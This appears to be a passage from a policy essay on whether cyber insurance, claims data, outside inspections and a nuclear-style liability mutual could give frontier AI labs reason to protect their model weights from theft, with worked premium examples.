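Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* is the most detailed attempt to link security controls to insurance claims. It matched customers' answers to the company's security questionnaire with American claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Marsh McLennan is a broker, so it earns money when companies buy cover.

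| Control | Chance of a claim or notice without it, compared with having it | Companies that said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 times | 96% |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 times | 35% |
| Advanced protection on individual computers | 2.23 times | 82% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 times | 24% |
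| Fake deceptive emails to test staff at least once a year | 1.76 times | 89% |

The first result may overstate that control's effect, because only 4 percent of companies lacked it and they probably lacked many others too. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so it can't show how much of the difference any one of them caused. The companies also described their own security, as ICS did. Companies that used MFA broadly were less likely to have an incident, by a factor of 1.44, but requiring it only for administrators showed no benefit. That supports asking where a company uses a control as well as whether it has one.

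Two later findings also come from sellers of insurance. Marsh reported that companies that rehearse their response to attacks were 13 percent less likely to suffer a material incident, according to Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. The insurer Coalition, which now employs Woods and has about 100,000 customers, found that those using one type of Cisco network device had five times the claim rate of their peers, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls*. Such data can help an ordinary company decide what to fix first, but it is much less useful for stopping spies, because their successful thefts may never lead to a claim.

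### Why weight theft is hard to insure

An insurer needs to estimate how much it would have to pay. If ransomware stops a factory, accountants can estimate the lost sales. The loss from copied model weights is harder to estimate because the lab can keep selling access to the model. That loss depends on whether a competitor uses the copy and how soon a better model replaces the stolen one. The lab and the insurer could avoid disputes over the size of the loss by agreeing on a fixed payment for any proven theft, but a large payment would weaken the lab's incentive to prevent theft.

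The main harm from a theft at an AI lab would fall on people outside the lab, and premiums for ordinary insurance against the lab's own losses don't reflect that harm. Premiums for liability insurance could, but only if the law made the lab pay for the harm, and courts are often reluctant to hold the victim of a theft responsible for what the thief does later.

Policies may also exclude the most capable attackers. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to cover losses from war and from attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Quietly copying a lab's weights might not meet that threshold, but insurers can write broader exclusions. An insurer that excludes state espionage has no financial reason to check whether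 a lab could stop it. After a theft, the insurer would also have a reason to blame a state, and the lab might be unable to disprove that claim.

There are also too few frontier labs for insurers to set prices from past claims. American insurers had about 4.4 million cyber policies in force in 2024 and received nearly 50,000 claims, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Suppose there were ten frontier labs, each with a 10 percent yearly chance of theft, and the labs noticed a quarter of thefts. Insurers would see one claim every four years on average, and the labs' systems would have changed completely between claims.

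Insurers could partly replace claims data with inspections. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends pricing AI risks with tests of a system's performance, which it compares to penetration tests. To price the risk of weight theft, an insurer could use an actual penetration test. But the premium would then depend on the testers' judgment, and a regulator could learn more from the testers' report than from the premium.

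Premiums are a rough measure of security even in the ordinary market. The NAIC reports that American cyber premiums fell 7 percent in 2024 while the number of claims rose almost 40 percent. Smaller ransom payments may explain part of the fall, but competition between insurers also affects prices.

### What AI developers can buy in 2026

Much of the existing cover for AI is accidental. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues explain that older policies often pay for harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers have begun to exclude it. Since January 2026, standard clauses have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage to others. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions.

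Specialist insurers now sell AI policies that cover failures such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Even if such a policy covered the theft of model weights, it would pay at most a quarter of the lab's own loss in the worked example. With so little to lose, an insurer would have little reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

#### The AIUC-1 standard

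AIUC, Trout's employer, also maintains AIUC-1, a security and safety standard for AI agents. A company must pass tests by an outside party to earn a certificate, and AIUC revises the standard every quarter. When *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares AIUC-1 with other standards, it discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC.

AIUC-1 requires test results, which makes it harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, and its frequent revisions suit a technology that changes quickly. But it is meant for businesses that deploy agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A certificate is therefore almost no evidence of whether a frontier lab protects its weights.

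An insurer could make RAND's SL3 controls a condition of cover. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable, and some building codes later required certification by such laboratories.

### The nuclear precedent

The best reply to these doubts comes from nuclear power, which also has few companies, rare accidents and harm that could fall mostly on outsiders. American law requires operators to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each large plant. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each can lose money because of another's carelessness.

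Insurers' engineers inspect nuclear plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants' operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The insurer that the operators jointly own considers those grades when it sets premiums. These inspections and grades let insurers tell good plants from bad ones without needing thousands of accidents to learn from. It is hard to say how much safer this has made the plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects them too.

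Trout proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI, with compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes and preferably comes from a specialist mutual for the few largest developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because it would then have no outside insurer to satisfy.

Compulsory liability insurance could make labs pay, through their premiums, for the harm their weak security causes others. In the worked example, high security effort costs the lab $60 million more than it saves, so the lab would choose it only if that effort lowered its premium by more than $60 million. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the insurer judges the lab's effort correctly and pays for the full $2 billion of harm to others whenever someone traces it to a stolen model.

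| Thefts that lead to a liability claim | Premium with low effort | Premium with high effort | Saving from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $600 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| A quarter | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| A tenth | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |

The policy would work in the first two cases but not the third. The break-even point is 15 percent of thefts leading to claims. If a quarter of thefts led to claims but the policy excluded thefts by states, and states committed half of all thefts, the saving would fall to $50 million and the lab would again choose low effort. The same would happen if the insurer relied on a weak inspection and its prices reflected only half the true difference in risk.

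Insurance would improve the security of model weights only if the law made labs liable for harm done with stolen models. Investigators would also have to trace enough of that harm to its source, which is much harder than tracing a radiation leak to a reactor. Insurers would need the right to send skilled testers into the lab, and a lab that failed their tests would have to fix its defenses or lose the insurance it needs to operate.

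The policy would also have to cover attacks by states. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, so a government might have to pay for losses above a set limit. The government could charge labs for that protection based on their security, but it would then need its own way to check their defenses.

A mutual would also ask AI labs to pay for one another's failures and open their defenses to shared inspectors. Nuclear operators accepted this when most were regional monopolies with little reason to fear competition from one another. AI labs compete directly, so they would probably need inspectors who work for the mutual and are barred from passing one lab's secrets to another.
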